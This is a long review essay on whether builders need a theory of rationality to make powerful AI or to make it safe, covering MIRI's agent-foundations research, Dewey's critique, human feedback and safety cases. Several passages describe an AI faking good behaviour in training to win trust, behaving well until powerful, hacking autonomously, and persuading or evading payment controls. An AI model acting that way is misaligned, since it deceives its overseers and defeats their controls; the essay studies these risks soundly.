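Another critic distinguished a general theory from a description of one case. We can expect a fairly simple theory of what continents can be like without expecting a simple formula for the coastline of Africa. Similarly, the theory of all possible minds could be simple even if a human brain is a mess. An opponent replied that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The school method of multiplying two 2-by-2 grids of numbers takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a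 less obvious method that takes seven. Later methods that need even fewer steps on huge grids are far more complicated. The critic answered that the school method is already good enough for most purposes, so a simple method of reasoning might be too.

Rohin Shah made the disagreement more practical by asking what people could build on a theory. Programmers can write a search engine without thinking about the logic gates inside a computer chip, because gates do almost exactly what the theory of gates predicts. A vaguer theory, such as one about how to manage a company, can help people manage a company but can't support several more layers of design. *Something like realism about rationality* reconstructs his argument as saying that real AI systems are at least two layers above any mathematical theory of rationality, and that such theories will stay too imprecise to support work at that level.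 One reply was that engineers can also build on imperfect parts. A computer keeps working when some of its transistors fail, because its designers allowed for failures. But this works only when designers know roughly how large the errors are, and no theory of rationality yet tells them that for a trained network.

A reader of Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), an essay defending mathematical research on agents, revived another exchange from the dispute. A commenter had imagined two groups of early astronomers, one insisting that planets move in circles and the other saying that nature is too complicated for any rule. The first group is wrong, but its successors discover the real laws because only they keep looking. Ngo replied that planets are unusually easy to formalise, and that if the question were what makes people happy or companies succeed, the group that experimented would learn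 more than the group that wrote elegant equations.

Ngo later restated his doubt as one about studying idealized limits. He gave the example of someone trying to discover evolution by studying perfect fitness. She would have imagined organisms that live forever and have unlimited offspring, which might have taught her nothing about finches. He suspected that studying perfect rationality would likewise reveal little about the AIs people were worried about. His suspicion fits the difficulties with AIXI, whose behaviour depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language.

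In September or October 2025, Ngo wrote in a comment on Altair's essay that his position had changed dramatically. He now endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism, though he said he would have to reread his own essay to say exactly how close. The comment gives no argument beyond a remark that we should treat sociology and ethics more like physics, so it is better evidence of what Ngo believes than of how intelligence works. His recent work also shows that a realist need not favour the existing theories. He thinks expected utility theory misses something important about agents, and he is looking for a theory that treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents.

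Realism about rationality is the view that a good theory of rationality exists, but it doesn't follow that people need the theory to build anything. For example, archers hit their targets for thousands of years before Newton, even though momentum is as formalisable as any quantity in science.

### What the builders of deep learning specified

To train a language model, developers choose training data and an architecture, which determines how numbers flow through the network. They also choose an objective, which assigns each output a penalty or reward, and a rule for adjusting the network's numerical settings, or weights. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. A training program shows the network some text and calculates the penalty for its prediction of the next piece. The program then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the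 penalty, and adjusts the weight slightly to lower it. After a vast number of repetitions, the model predicts well. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks whose results a program can check.

This procedure doesn't specify when to trust a witness, how to divide a long task into parts or what to do when a plan fails. The models still learned to do such things well enough to finish some tasks that take a skilled person many hours. Unless the procedure contains an explicit theory of rationality that has gone unnoticed, developers don't need one to reach the present level of capability.

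A defender can question whether these systems are general. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo observes that AIs solved several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people had expected them to need. An impressive result on one task is therefore poor evidence of power in the sense used here. This objection is strong against chess programs but weaker against a language model that can write software, discuss medieval law and solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles, although the model's uneven performance leaves some room for it.

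The earlier history of AI supports the same conclusion. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), reviewed 70 years of AI research. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first built human knowledge of the subject into their systems. As computing became cheaper, general methods of search and learning overtook those systems. Sutton advised building systems that can make discoveries, rather than building in what people have already discovered. His account simplifies the history a little, since human ideas about images and language also shaped the successful architectures. He was also writing mainly about knowledge of particular subjects, so McCarthy could have agreed with him and replied that search and learning are the kind of general principles McCarthy himself had in mind. Even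 so, developers can succeed with these principles without knowing how the finished system reasons.

Theory has sometimes come first. Altair notes that people invented the first general-purpose programming languages before they built computers that could run them, and that physicists worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before there were quantum computers. He hopes a theory of agents can likewise come early. Commenters disputed part of his history, recalling that Alan Turing's 1936 paper answered a problem in pure mathematics and was only later used in building computers. One commenter, in the longest reply, suspected that computation was a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition, and that people remember such successes and forget the elegant theories that produced nothing useful. Altair's cases show that theorists can get ahead of engineers, but they would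 support McCarthy's forecast only if they also showed that the engineers couldn't have succeeded without the theorists.

### Theory in the network and theory in the objective

One reply to the deep-learning record is that training discovers rational structure that the network's builders don't understand. Some evidence supports this. Small networks trained only to predict symbols came to represent an ideal observer's credences, and a network trained on Othello moves came to represent the board. In a comment on Altair's essay, Cole Wyeth reports a prediction, inspired by Solomonoff's theory, that language models would be reasonably good at predicting the output of randomly chosen programs without special training. Apparently they are. He also cites Peter Bloem's finding that practising on a similar artificial task makes a network better at predicting ordinary text. Wyeth calls the connection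 very loose.

If the reply is right and every powerful network contains a good approximation to Bayesian reasoning, that would support the claim that powerful AIs have rational working parts. But it would count against the claim that their builders need a theory of rationality, because training would have produced those parts without the builders having to understand them.

The other reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that developers did use parts of the formal theory, because they wrote them into the objective. The usual penalty in language training, measured in bits, is logarithmic. Suppose that in some context the next word is "rain" 70% of the time. A model that assigns "rain" a probability of 0.7, and the alternative 0.3, receives an average penalty of 0.88 bits. Assigning "rain" 0.5 would raise the average to 1 bit, and assigning it 0.9 would raise it to 1.10. The average penalty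 is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones, because the logarithmic penalty is a strictly proper scoring rule. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome would have rewarded false certainty instead, so the choice of penalty matters, and probability theory explains why.

Reinforcement learning borrows from the theory of choice, so modern AI draws partly on formal accounts of rationality. The standard objective in reinforcement learning is the average total reward a policy earns, which is the formula for expected utility with reward in place of utility. A training program lets the model attempt a task many times and makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that earned more reward than usual.

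Even so, developers used little theory of rationality compared with what McCarthy forecast they would need. The training objective defines a good result but leaves open how to reach it. Statisticians were using logarithmic scores, and engineers were calculating expected rewards, decades before anyone trained a large language model, so developers could take the mathematics from a textbook. Training on such an objective doesn't guarantee that the finished model will have coherent beliefs or maximise anything, as its answers about probabilities and preferences show.

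### Alchemy and chemistry

Yudkowsky's early remark about building a "working rationalist" can express the strong form of the claim, but he now describes the record much as his critics do. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, on the book's website, says that recent progress came from finding ways to "grow" AIs, after attempts to understand intelligence had led to years of dead ends. Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's AI to alchemy and ask whether it could ever have a chemistry.

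Like AI developers, alchemists could make useful things without a theory of why their methods worked. They learned to distil alcohol and make strong acids by following recipes, without knowing what an element was. But the comparison is unfair to AI developers, who can often forecast how well a large model will predict text on average by extrapolating from smaller ones. Alchemists had no such formula for making gold. Developers can't yet forecast nearly as well which particular abilities and habits the larger model will have, and they have a poor understanding of the mechanisms behind them.

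Yudkowsky and Soares think a science of intelligence, comparable to chemistry, is possible. In *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, they answer "Probably". They note that scientists once believed living things contained a vital force beyond physics and chemistry, and that research has since explained many such mysteries. More or less the same genes gave people brains that could make hand axes and, much later, nuclear reactors. Without a common principle behind these achievements, they argue, people would have needed a separate part of the brain for reactors, as bees have brains specialised for hives. They think parts of the theory already exist, such as Solomonoff's account of what makes one hypothesis simpler than another. They also argue that AIs that work do so for reasons, because AIs succeed too consistently in too many areas for chance to explain it.

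These arguments make it likely that there is something to understand, but the explanation may be very long. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a language model may have no complete and short description, because the same behaviour may come from machinery in a thousand different places inside it. They reply that chemists know what fire is and how to start one, even though nobody can predict which splinter of a log will become the first ember to float away. Likewise, a theory of intelligence might explain what all capable minds have in common without explaining the details of ChatGPT.

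They write that superhuman AI could kill us even if nobody could ever understand it. Whether such understanding is possible matters to them mainly because a mature science might one day let people build such a system and survive.

### Which versions of the claim survive

The claim that no process can produce a powerful mind without a theory of rationality is false, because evolution produced human minds without one. Deep learning has also refuted the narrower claim that human engineers need such a theory, at least for systems as capable as today's. Someone could still hold that training AIs without a theory will stop working at some higher level of capability, and that only people with a theory will get further. The evidence so far doesn't rule this out, but it doesn't support any particular stopping point, and networks have already passed many that sceptics proposed.

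It is more plausible that builders need a theory of rationality to make a powerful AI efficiently than that they need one to make it at all. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model is trained on, so much better ways of learning must be possible, and a theory might lead developers to them. Salamon and colleagues asked about efficient algorithms, and heavy spending on training has not settled that question. If a theory cut the cost of training a thousandfold, companies that had it would have an enormous advantage. But a competitor with enough chips could still build a powerful AI without the theory, though it would take longer and spend more.

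McCarthy may also have been right that AI needs both theoretical breakthroughs and a large engineering project, but wrong about which comes first. The large engineering projects came first, with ideas about architectures and training but no compact theory of thought. If the resulting AIs become good enough at research, they may find the theory themselves.

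## Whether builders need such a theory to make a powerful AI safe

Soares has said that he would worry considerably less about AI if developers had to understand good reasoning before they could build a highly capable system, because anyone able to build one would then already know a good deal about how to direct it. He expects instead that developers can build one without this understanding. He also expects the resulting system to be much harder to align, meaning harder to make reliably pursue the goals people intend for it, so on this view the success of deep learning is a reason for alarm.

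MIRI held this position by 2014. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that building an aligned system requires theory that building a misaligned one does not. They warned that people might build powerful AI long before anyone had the tools to use it safely. Their argument is only about building a safe AI, whereas Yudkowsky's 2006 remark was about building an AI at all.

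They distrust tests because an automated search can find solutions its designers never imagined. In 2002, Bird and Layzell described an evolutionary program that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this trick in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant.

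Passing many tests also gives only limited assurance. If an AI passes all of 3,000 independent tests, we can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks of the same kind. It could still fail almost 1,000 times in a million such tasks, and we can't assume the same limit holds for tasks unlike the tests.

### Highly reliable agent design

MIRI's response was highly reliable agent design (HRAD), research that aims to describe the basics of reasoning and decision-making completely and in a principled way. Soares and Fallenstein divided it into four topics. Three correspond to gaps in AIXI and related models: how an agent should learn about a world that contains it, how it should choose when others can predict it, and how it should handle uncertainty about logical facts. The fourth, Vingean reflection, is how an agent can reason reliably about a more intelligent one, such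 as a successor it is designing. HRAD was part of a larger programme that also covered how to specify an AI's goals and how to build an AI that lets its programmers correct it.

Even a simple goal can raise one of these problems. Suppose designers want an AI to maximise the amount of diamond in the world, and they define diamond as carbon atoms in a particular arrangement. If the AI starts modelling the world with quantum physics, its model may contain nothing labelled "atom". The designers then need a way to identify diamonds in the new model, or the goal no longer refers to anything.

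Soares and Fallenstein thought that justified confidence in a system requires knowing exactly what problem it should solve and why it will succeed. Builders can't know why a system will work until they have a practical design, but theorists can start defining the problem straight away. Their example was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal player that traces every possible continuation to the end of the game and then reasons backwards. No computer can finish that calculation, but practical programs approximate it, so programmers can use it to judge whether a shortcut makes sense.

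### The argument, premise by premise

In 2017 Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder that had to decide how much to support MIRI. Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, reports that he and others spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed cases for HRAD. None of them satisfied him, so he fell back on a simpler one:

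1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and for many plausible systems people won't be able to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions, its builders will probably make many mistakes in its design.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. So without such a description, builders are likely to make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe.

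Dewey broadly accepted the first premise. On the third, he agreed only that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. Soares also softened the third premise in a comment on Dewey's post, saying that many mistakes that seem small early in design make the resulting system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. That decision is still a major source of security flaws.

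Soares did not expect an AI's code to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought a system with a serious design flaw would most likely not work, or else would be so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to release it. He expected a careful team to fail mainly by getting stuck, unable to build the AI or to work out how to align it in a reasonable time. This version is more believable, but it needs a further premise, because getting stuck leads to catastrophe only if the team releases the system anyway or a less careful rival overtakes it.

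The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Builders can know what they are doing without a satisfying description of how an AI should reason. A dog trainer can learn which dogs bite, and why, without a theory of the ideal dog. Defenders of HRAD can answer that the trainer is much cleverer than the dog and can recover from a few bites and learn from them.

Dewey thought HRAD's value lay in revealing problems nobody had foreseen, as basic science often does. Soares gave this less weight because MIRI already had particular failures in mind. For example, an AI's goal might match the intended one while the AI is weak but diverge as the AI becomes more capable. He expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many such failures at once. He said MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any AI that reasons realistically about the physical world has to deal with it, and developers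 will struggle to direct the AI's reasoning if they don't understand it.

### Reasoning that designers understand and reasoning they don't

One way to defend the second premise is to distinguish an AI's top-level reasoning from its subsystem reasoning. Top-level reasoning consists of the algorithms that designers chose and understand. Subsystem reasoning is any reasoning those algorithms produce that designers don't understand in the same way. In AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, the top level includes a search through possible moves and a rule for learning from games. The subsystem reasoning is whatever its neural network does when it estimates how promising a move is. In a large language model, almost everything of interest happens in the subsystem.

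MIRI thought an AI able to transform the world would have to be good at planning, including plans that take months or years to carry out. It worried that if designers don't know how to write such planning into the AI's top level, training may produce it in a subsystem, along with a goal nobody chose. Good performance wouldn't reveal the goal, because an AI that wanted to gain its developers' trust for some other purpose could do as well in training as one that wanted to please them. With a theory of good reasoning, designers could put the planning where they could read it, though they would still have to give the AI the right goal.

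Critics doubted several of these steps. An AI might plan well only within one area. AlphaGo, for example, plans Go moves but has no model of the physical world. Training might also limit which goals can develop, especially if developers score a system directly on the task they care about. The claim about where planning would appear has held up well, since developers didn't program planning into today's models by hand. It is much less clear whether training tends to produce arbitrary goals.

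### A theory for one safe system or for every system

Defenders of HRAD have not always been making the same claim. Rice and Manheim separate four cases for the research, each of which requires it to produce something different and faces different objections:

| Case | What the research has to produce | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful insight into AI safety | The same insights might speed up dangerous AI |
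| Deconfusion | Much clearer ideas about agents and reasoning, with or without a finished theory | Other research also clarifies these ideas, and rough ideas may not help with real systems |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an advanced agent from the ground up | There may be no such theory, or it may not help with the AI that people actually build |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | The same, with a much more demanding goal |

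The incidental utility case for highly reliable agent design (HRAD) is the easiest to defend because it doesn't depend on HRAD being necessary. Wei Dai, an independent researcher, has argued that decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure might fail. He has also said he stopped working on decision theory partly because it might advance AI capabilities.

According to the other three cases for HRAD, it is the most important kind of safety research, and nobody can align an AI smarter than people without it. Yudkowsky has compared trying to align such an AI without it to flying a rocket to the Moon before anyone has invented calculus. The deconfusion case doesn't require realism about rationality. Demski, for example, doubts that there is a true rationality or a true decision theory to find, but he thinks safety work is fairly hopeless while people are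 still so confused about what those words describe.

Precise specification and prediction differ in how many systems the theory has to fit. Precise specification needs a theory that lets us understand and predict, to our satisfaction, how at least one advanced AI will act, and its builders can choose which one. Prediction needs a theory that does this for every advanced AI, including a neural network that nobody understands. Precise specification is therefore much easier, just as it is easier for an architect to certify a house she designed than for an inspector to certify any building in the city.

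A theory that fits only some designs would be easier to develop, but it may not be enough. If the first powerful AI is a trained network, a theory that fits a more transparent design will help only if developers switch to that design, and they may not if it is slower or costs more. A theory that fits every system would avoid this problem, but it may not be achievable. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no general procedure can work out what every possible program will do, though that doesn't rule out rough predictions about the kinds of agent that training tends to produce.

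Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for such a theory on the grounds that it would help with prediction, although some critics seemed to be arguing against that view. John Wentworth does want a theory for this purpose. He compares it to statistical mechanics, which adds nothing in principle to the laws of quantum mechanics but lets physicists predict things they could never calculate from those laws directly.

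### Dewey's doubts

Dewey mainly doubted whether HRAD would apply to the first advanced AIs, and he tentatively put the chance at about 25%. He couldn't find a case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI hoped for much more than inspiration. He also thought that calling a neural network an approximation of Solomonoff induction might be correct but useless for working out how the network could fail.

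Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. He gave the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as better examples of useful theory. Their work shows that basic theory can help with AI, but in language models it has mainly contributed to the training objective, which gives developers limited assurance about the resulting network.

One commenter suggested a more modest role for HRAD. When several processes in a program share the same data, they can easily corrupt it or wait for each other forever. Programmers use temporal logic to state requirements such as "a process that requests a resource will eventually get it". The logic leaves out most of what matters about the program, including its speed, but it makes these errors easier to avoid. HRAD might likewise supply exact requirements for part of an AI. This would work best if programmers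 wrote that part themselves. In a trained network, they would first have to find the part the requirement applied to.

Dewey also took it as a bad sign that few AI researchers supported HRAD. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers about five HRAD papers, and it concluded that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. Dewey knew of a counterexample in MIRI's decision theory, which he thought was a significant advance in philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up. A commenter pointed out that the four advisers on the MIRI grant all had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. The reviews are therefore weak evidence about whether the theory is right, but better evidence about whether it would help people who build neural networks.

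Given both doubts, Dewey thought there was about a 20% chance that HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI by the time anyone could build advanced AI. The estimate assumed that HRAD reached maturity and that little other alignment research took place.

### Learning to reason from humans

Dewey saw more promise in "learning to reason from humans", which he based mainly on the work of AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Developers usually train a system to produce good results by whatever reasoning works. With this approach, they would train the reasoning itself to match human examples or win human approval. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. The AI could also learn to consult people when a situation was unfamiliar or an action might do great harm.

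Christiano argued that such an AI would not need a perfect understanding of human values, because even a vague one is enough to guess that people don't want to be killed. An AI that is roughly right will also ask people what they want and avoid manipulating them, which should bring it closer to being exactly right.

Dewey was about 75% confident that other research, especially this approach, was more promising than HRAD. Accounting for that research lowered his estimate of the chance that HRAD would be very helpful from 20% to 10%, since he thought it would make HRAD unnecessary in about half the cases where HRAD would otherwise have helped. He still wanted some HRAD work to continue, because other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size.

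A commenter objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. The commenter's example of a possible fault was that an AI might avoid a dangerous but very effective way of reasoning because people disapprove of it, and could then lose out to an AI whose developers don't care. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to be easier to criticise than MIRI's. He also expected MIRI to run into many of the same problems, since Solomonoff induction and logical inductors can be unreliable in much the same ways as machine learning.

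### The judgements of 2017 in hindsight

Dewey's doubt about applicability looks right so far. The most capable AIs are neural networks, and HRAD has played no obvious part in making them safer. His credences of 20% and 10% are harder to assess, because they were conditional on HRAD reaching maturity, which it never did. HRAD also had far less money than its rivals. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI.

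Human feedback became central to AI development. Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) recounts how Christiano and others at OpenAI worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way, to those of a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that had learned only from example answers.

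This differs somewhat from what Dewey recommended, because the raters judged answers, whereas his argument for safety depended on people endorsing each step of the reasoning. Training on tasks that a program checks is even further from his proposal, since it rewards any reasoning that gets the right result. Ngo observes that the engineering work separated almost immediately from the theoretical proposals that motivated it. The popularity of human feedback is therefore little evidence that Dewey's preferred approach would make a powerful AI safe.

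The results are better than HRAD's defenders might have predicted, but not reassuring. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' specifications, but that alignment has not improved as fast as the stakes have risen. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) similarly argues that properties of language models make the problem easier than people once feared, but that the work probably won't be finished in time. It gives a rough guess that 10% to 20% is done.

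Dewey also expected that if a lack of basic understanding was dangerous, it would cause some failures early enough for people to learn from them. He made an exception for an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. Early failures have happened, including cases of autonomous hacking in 2026. But an AI that breaks into a computer seems more likely to have the wrong goals, or too few limits on pursuing them, than to be confused about logical uncertainty. The failures show that developers don't understand their systems well enough, but not that HRAD would provide the understanding they lack.

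### Other ways to know what a system will do

Builders might get the understanding they need by studying the trained network. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network represents and how it uses those representations, as they did with the Othello network's representation of the board. If they could do the same with a frontier model's goals, they would have direct evidence of why that system will do what it should. Soares and Fallenstein thought this part of the problem had to wait.

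The difficulty is knowing what to look for. Researchers could find the Othello board because they knew the rules and could write down the correct board after every move. Nobody can say as exactly what it means for a network to have a goal or intend to deceive. A defender of HRAD can therefore argue that interpretability will eventually need the missing theory. That may be true if the aim is a guarantee, but a rough idea could be enough for less ambitious purposes, just as people caught liars before anyone had a theory of lying.

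A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long prepared them, and in September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case doesn't have to explain how the AI reasons. For example, a company that lets an AI pay its bills could argue that the AI can't send more than $500 without a person's approval, that a separate program records every payment, and that staff caught 99 out of 100 fake invoices in a trial. If those claims are true, these controls limit the damage the AI can do, whatever its goals are.

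Such a safety case becomes weaker as the AI becomes more capable. The AI might persuade the person who approves payments, or find a way around the limit as unexpected as the oscillator's radio. The company would then also have to show that the AI wouldn't try to get around these controls, which requires knowing something about its goals. Writing a safety case makes it easier to see that this evidence is missing, but the evidence itself has to come from interpretability, theory or other research.

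### Who still works on the theory

MIRI is no longer the main home of this research. MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with its Agent Foundations team, after considering whether to keep it as an independent group with its own funding. A commenter was surprised, because MIRI wants to pause AI development and the benefit of a pause is that it gives people time to solve such problems. A reply on MIRI's behalf cited its leaders' pessimism about the field, though MIRI still sponsored some other alignment research. Several former members sought funding through a new organisation, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), but it received relatively little.

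MIRI now focuses on communications and governance. MIRI (2025) describes its governance work as finding ways to halt the development of superintelligence and discussing them with policymakers. New donations have since roughly tripled its reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI's posts from autumn 2026 are about policy and include a memo on China's willingness to engage in AI governance.

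Others continue the theoretical work, including Wentworth and the researchers extending AIXI to agents inside their own worlds. Ngo has joined them. He thinks MIRI and Christiano both wanted to understand intelligence mainly to build an aligned AI from scratch, whereas he hopes to use that understanding to align the neural networks that companies would build anyway. That requires a theory that fits more than one carefully chosen design, though it doesn't have to fit every possible agent. A good early sign would be a theory that let researchers predict how a trained network will behave in a new situation where tests and interpretability had given them no warning.

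## How rational the developers themselves must be

Until researchers have such a theory, developers must decide on incomplete evidence whether a trained network is safe enough to keep training, connect to the internet or sell. These decisions depend heavily on how well developers reason, and even one who understands expected utility perfectly may talk herself into releasing a model she should have held back.

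Trial and error corrects bad engineering ideas much better than it corrects bad release decisions. An engineer can have twenty bad ideas for each good one and still make steady progress, whereas a company decides whether to release a major model only a few times a year. The people who decide have money and reputation at stake, and the harm from a wrong decision may take months to appear or be too great to undo. So a company could be excellent at making AI more powerful but bad at judging when to stop.

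### A creationist with an AI project

In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, an essay from September 28, 2008, Yudkowsky recalls lunch with the head of a major corporation's research project, whose declared goal was artificial general intelligence. The man had funding, a great deal of computing power and better academic credentials than Yudkowsky. When Yudkowsky mentioned evolutionary psychology, he discovered that the man was a creationist. Yudkowsky realised then that nobody has to pass a test before starting such a project.

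Yudkowsky also thought the man would fail. He wrote that a creationist can't be "enough of an expert on thinking" to build a general AI, or enough of an expert at thinking to find the truth in a confusing new science. Expertise on thinking requires a theory of minds, and he held that someone who hasn't learned to explain minds in terms of parts that aren't minds won't know how to make one. Thinking well also depends on habit, and a person who can reject the evidence for evolution may misjudge other evidence too.

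People often reason well in one subject and badly in another, which is a problem for this inference. The chemist Kary Mullis won a Nobel Prize for a widely used method of copying DNA, but he denied that HIV causes AIDS. Yudkowsky expected readers to bring up Newton, who was a Christian, and replied that Newton's problem was much easier. That may be so, but it doesn't show that harder problems require good judgement about everything.

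A commenter on the essay offered a better defence, arguing that a creationist has false beliefs about how natural intelligence arose and so will make mistakes about artificial intelligence. This would matter a great deal to someone trying to write down the principles of thought, but much less to someone training a neural network, because the training program adjusts the weights in the same way whatever its operator believes about evolution.

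Yudkowsky's explanation of who started these projects is more convincing. He wrote that in the early days people as able as McCarthy worked on general AI because nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008 the most able researchers knew their limits and worked on narrower problems, so general AI attracted people who didn't understand the difficulty.

How well developers must reason also depends partly on how many of them there are, because a similar selection can affect decisions about release. Suppose five companies each have a system that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 90% chance of recognising this. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, leaving a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. To keep that chance below 5%, each company would need about a 99% chance of recognising the danger.

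Yudkowsky worried about the people he met as a group, "the mob of them", rather than as individuals, because the group could learn from its members' partial successes and accumulate useful tricks. He thought even an average engineer was a far better designer than evolution, which had produced human minds. A community that kept and shared its lucky successes might therefore produce an AI, with about as little precise control over the result as evolution had. One commenter expected general AI to come from small, continuous improvements to products such as Google's search engine.

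This concession has held up better than the rest of the essay. Today's models came from a large community that published its results, copied what worked and didn't know in detail how the finished systems would reason. Its members succeeded without being experts on thinking in Yudkowsky's sense. But this doesn't show that merely above-average scientists could have built the models, because many of the ablest people in computer science have joined the field since he wrote the essay. Yudkowsky had allowed for this, writing that a breakthrough might attract more capable researchers.

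### Yudkowsky's own mistake

Two days later, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky examined his own record. In late 2002 he had looked back at his 1997 proposals for building an AI and concluded that, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have been disastrous. By 2001 he had noticed that an AI's goals might be a problem, but he carried on and even constructed careful arguments for going ahead at full speed and tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake.

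He gives several reasons for the delay. He didn't know enough to see how large the risk was. Researchers also lost status by saying "I'm not ready", because colleagues and the public were interested in people who had code or were about to write some. And he suspects that AI researchers find it easy to imagine a rival beating them and hard to imagine killing everyone by their own error, so only the first possibility affects what they do. He drew from this the rule that he should not proceed until he knew positively that doing so was safe.

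This is one man's memory of his own motives, and nobody built the designs, so the judgement that they were dangerous is also his. But a company that has promised investors a new model by autumn faces the same pressure to find arguments for going ahead, with far more money at stake.

His rule has a drawback, however. A commenter, apparently Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued that anyone who tries to solve safety without a concrete AI design will probably miss important things and finish after someone who hadn't waited. Another commenter replied that getting somewhere faster is pointless unless you know the destination is good. Both points can be true. If a careless rival will go ahead anyway, even a developer who reasons perfectly may have only bad options.

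### Intelligence and rationality in people

AI companies hire people who are very good at hard technical problems. If such people were also much less prone to errors of judgement, hiring them would do much to make the companies rational. Psychologists have studied how ability relates to judgement by comparing scores on intelligence tests with scores on tests of reasoning.

In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but many people answer 10p, which would make the bat £1.10 and the total £1.20. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, report that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got the problem wrong.

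Another problem concerns a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. People most often answer 95% when asked how likely it is that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has the disease. Among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the chance is about 2%.

Stanovich and West put the correlation between intelligence and performance on a range of such tasks at roughly 0.20 to 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If both abilities follow the usual bell curves, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would do better on such a task 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

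Single tasks are noisy, and noise makes correlations look weaker than they are. To reduce this problem, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 people several tests of each ability and estimated what the tests of each kind had in common. The correlation rose to 0.54, so the more intelligent of two people would also be the more rational about 68% of the time. That is strong by the standards of psychology, but many very intelligent people can still reason badly. The participants also varied widely in ability, and differences in intelligence would probably explain less of the variation in rationality among people whom a company has already selected for high intelligence.

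Part of the remaining gap may come from the difference between what people can do and what they are inclined to do. Anyone who can program a computer can work out the price of the ball, but they have to notice that their first answer needs checking. Toplak, West and Stanovich found, in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, that a short test of problems like the bat-and-ball one predicted performance on many other tests of bias better than measures of cognitive ability did. Burgoyne and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people with poorer decision-making skills had more bad life outcomes, even after the researchers controlled for intelligence.

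The most worrying result for AI companies concerns myside bias, the habit of weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes. Stanovich, West and Toplak, in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, report that studies using many different methods have found very little relation between this bias and intelligence. AI developers probably do better than most people on the disease problem, because they have studied probability. But when they ask whether the model they have spent a year building is safe, they already have a preferred answer, and their intelligence and knowledge of Bayes' rule probably won't protect them much.

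All this evidence comes from short tasks with little at stake, and most of the participants in the earlier studies were students. Nobody has shown that people who do well on such tests make better decisions about releasing AI. Still, the results undermine the assumption that a company of brilliant people must have good judgement.

### How to make a team sane enough

In 2012 Wei Dai raised the problem for a small group unusually worried about safety. Some people at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, thought someone should at least investigate whether a safe AI was feasible before deciding whether to build one. In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough*, Dai pointed out that even this investigation could be dangerous. ("Friendly AI" was the usual name for AI with goals that are good for people.) The investigators might overrate their abilities, grow attached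 to being AI researchers, or refuse to give up because of the work they had already done. If most of them decided to stop, a dissenter could leave and use what the team had learned to start her own project.

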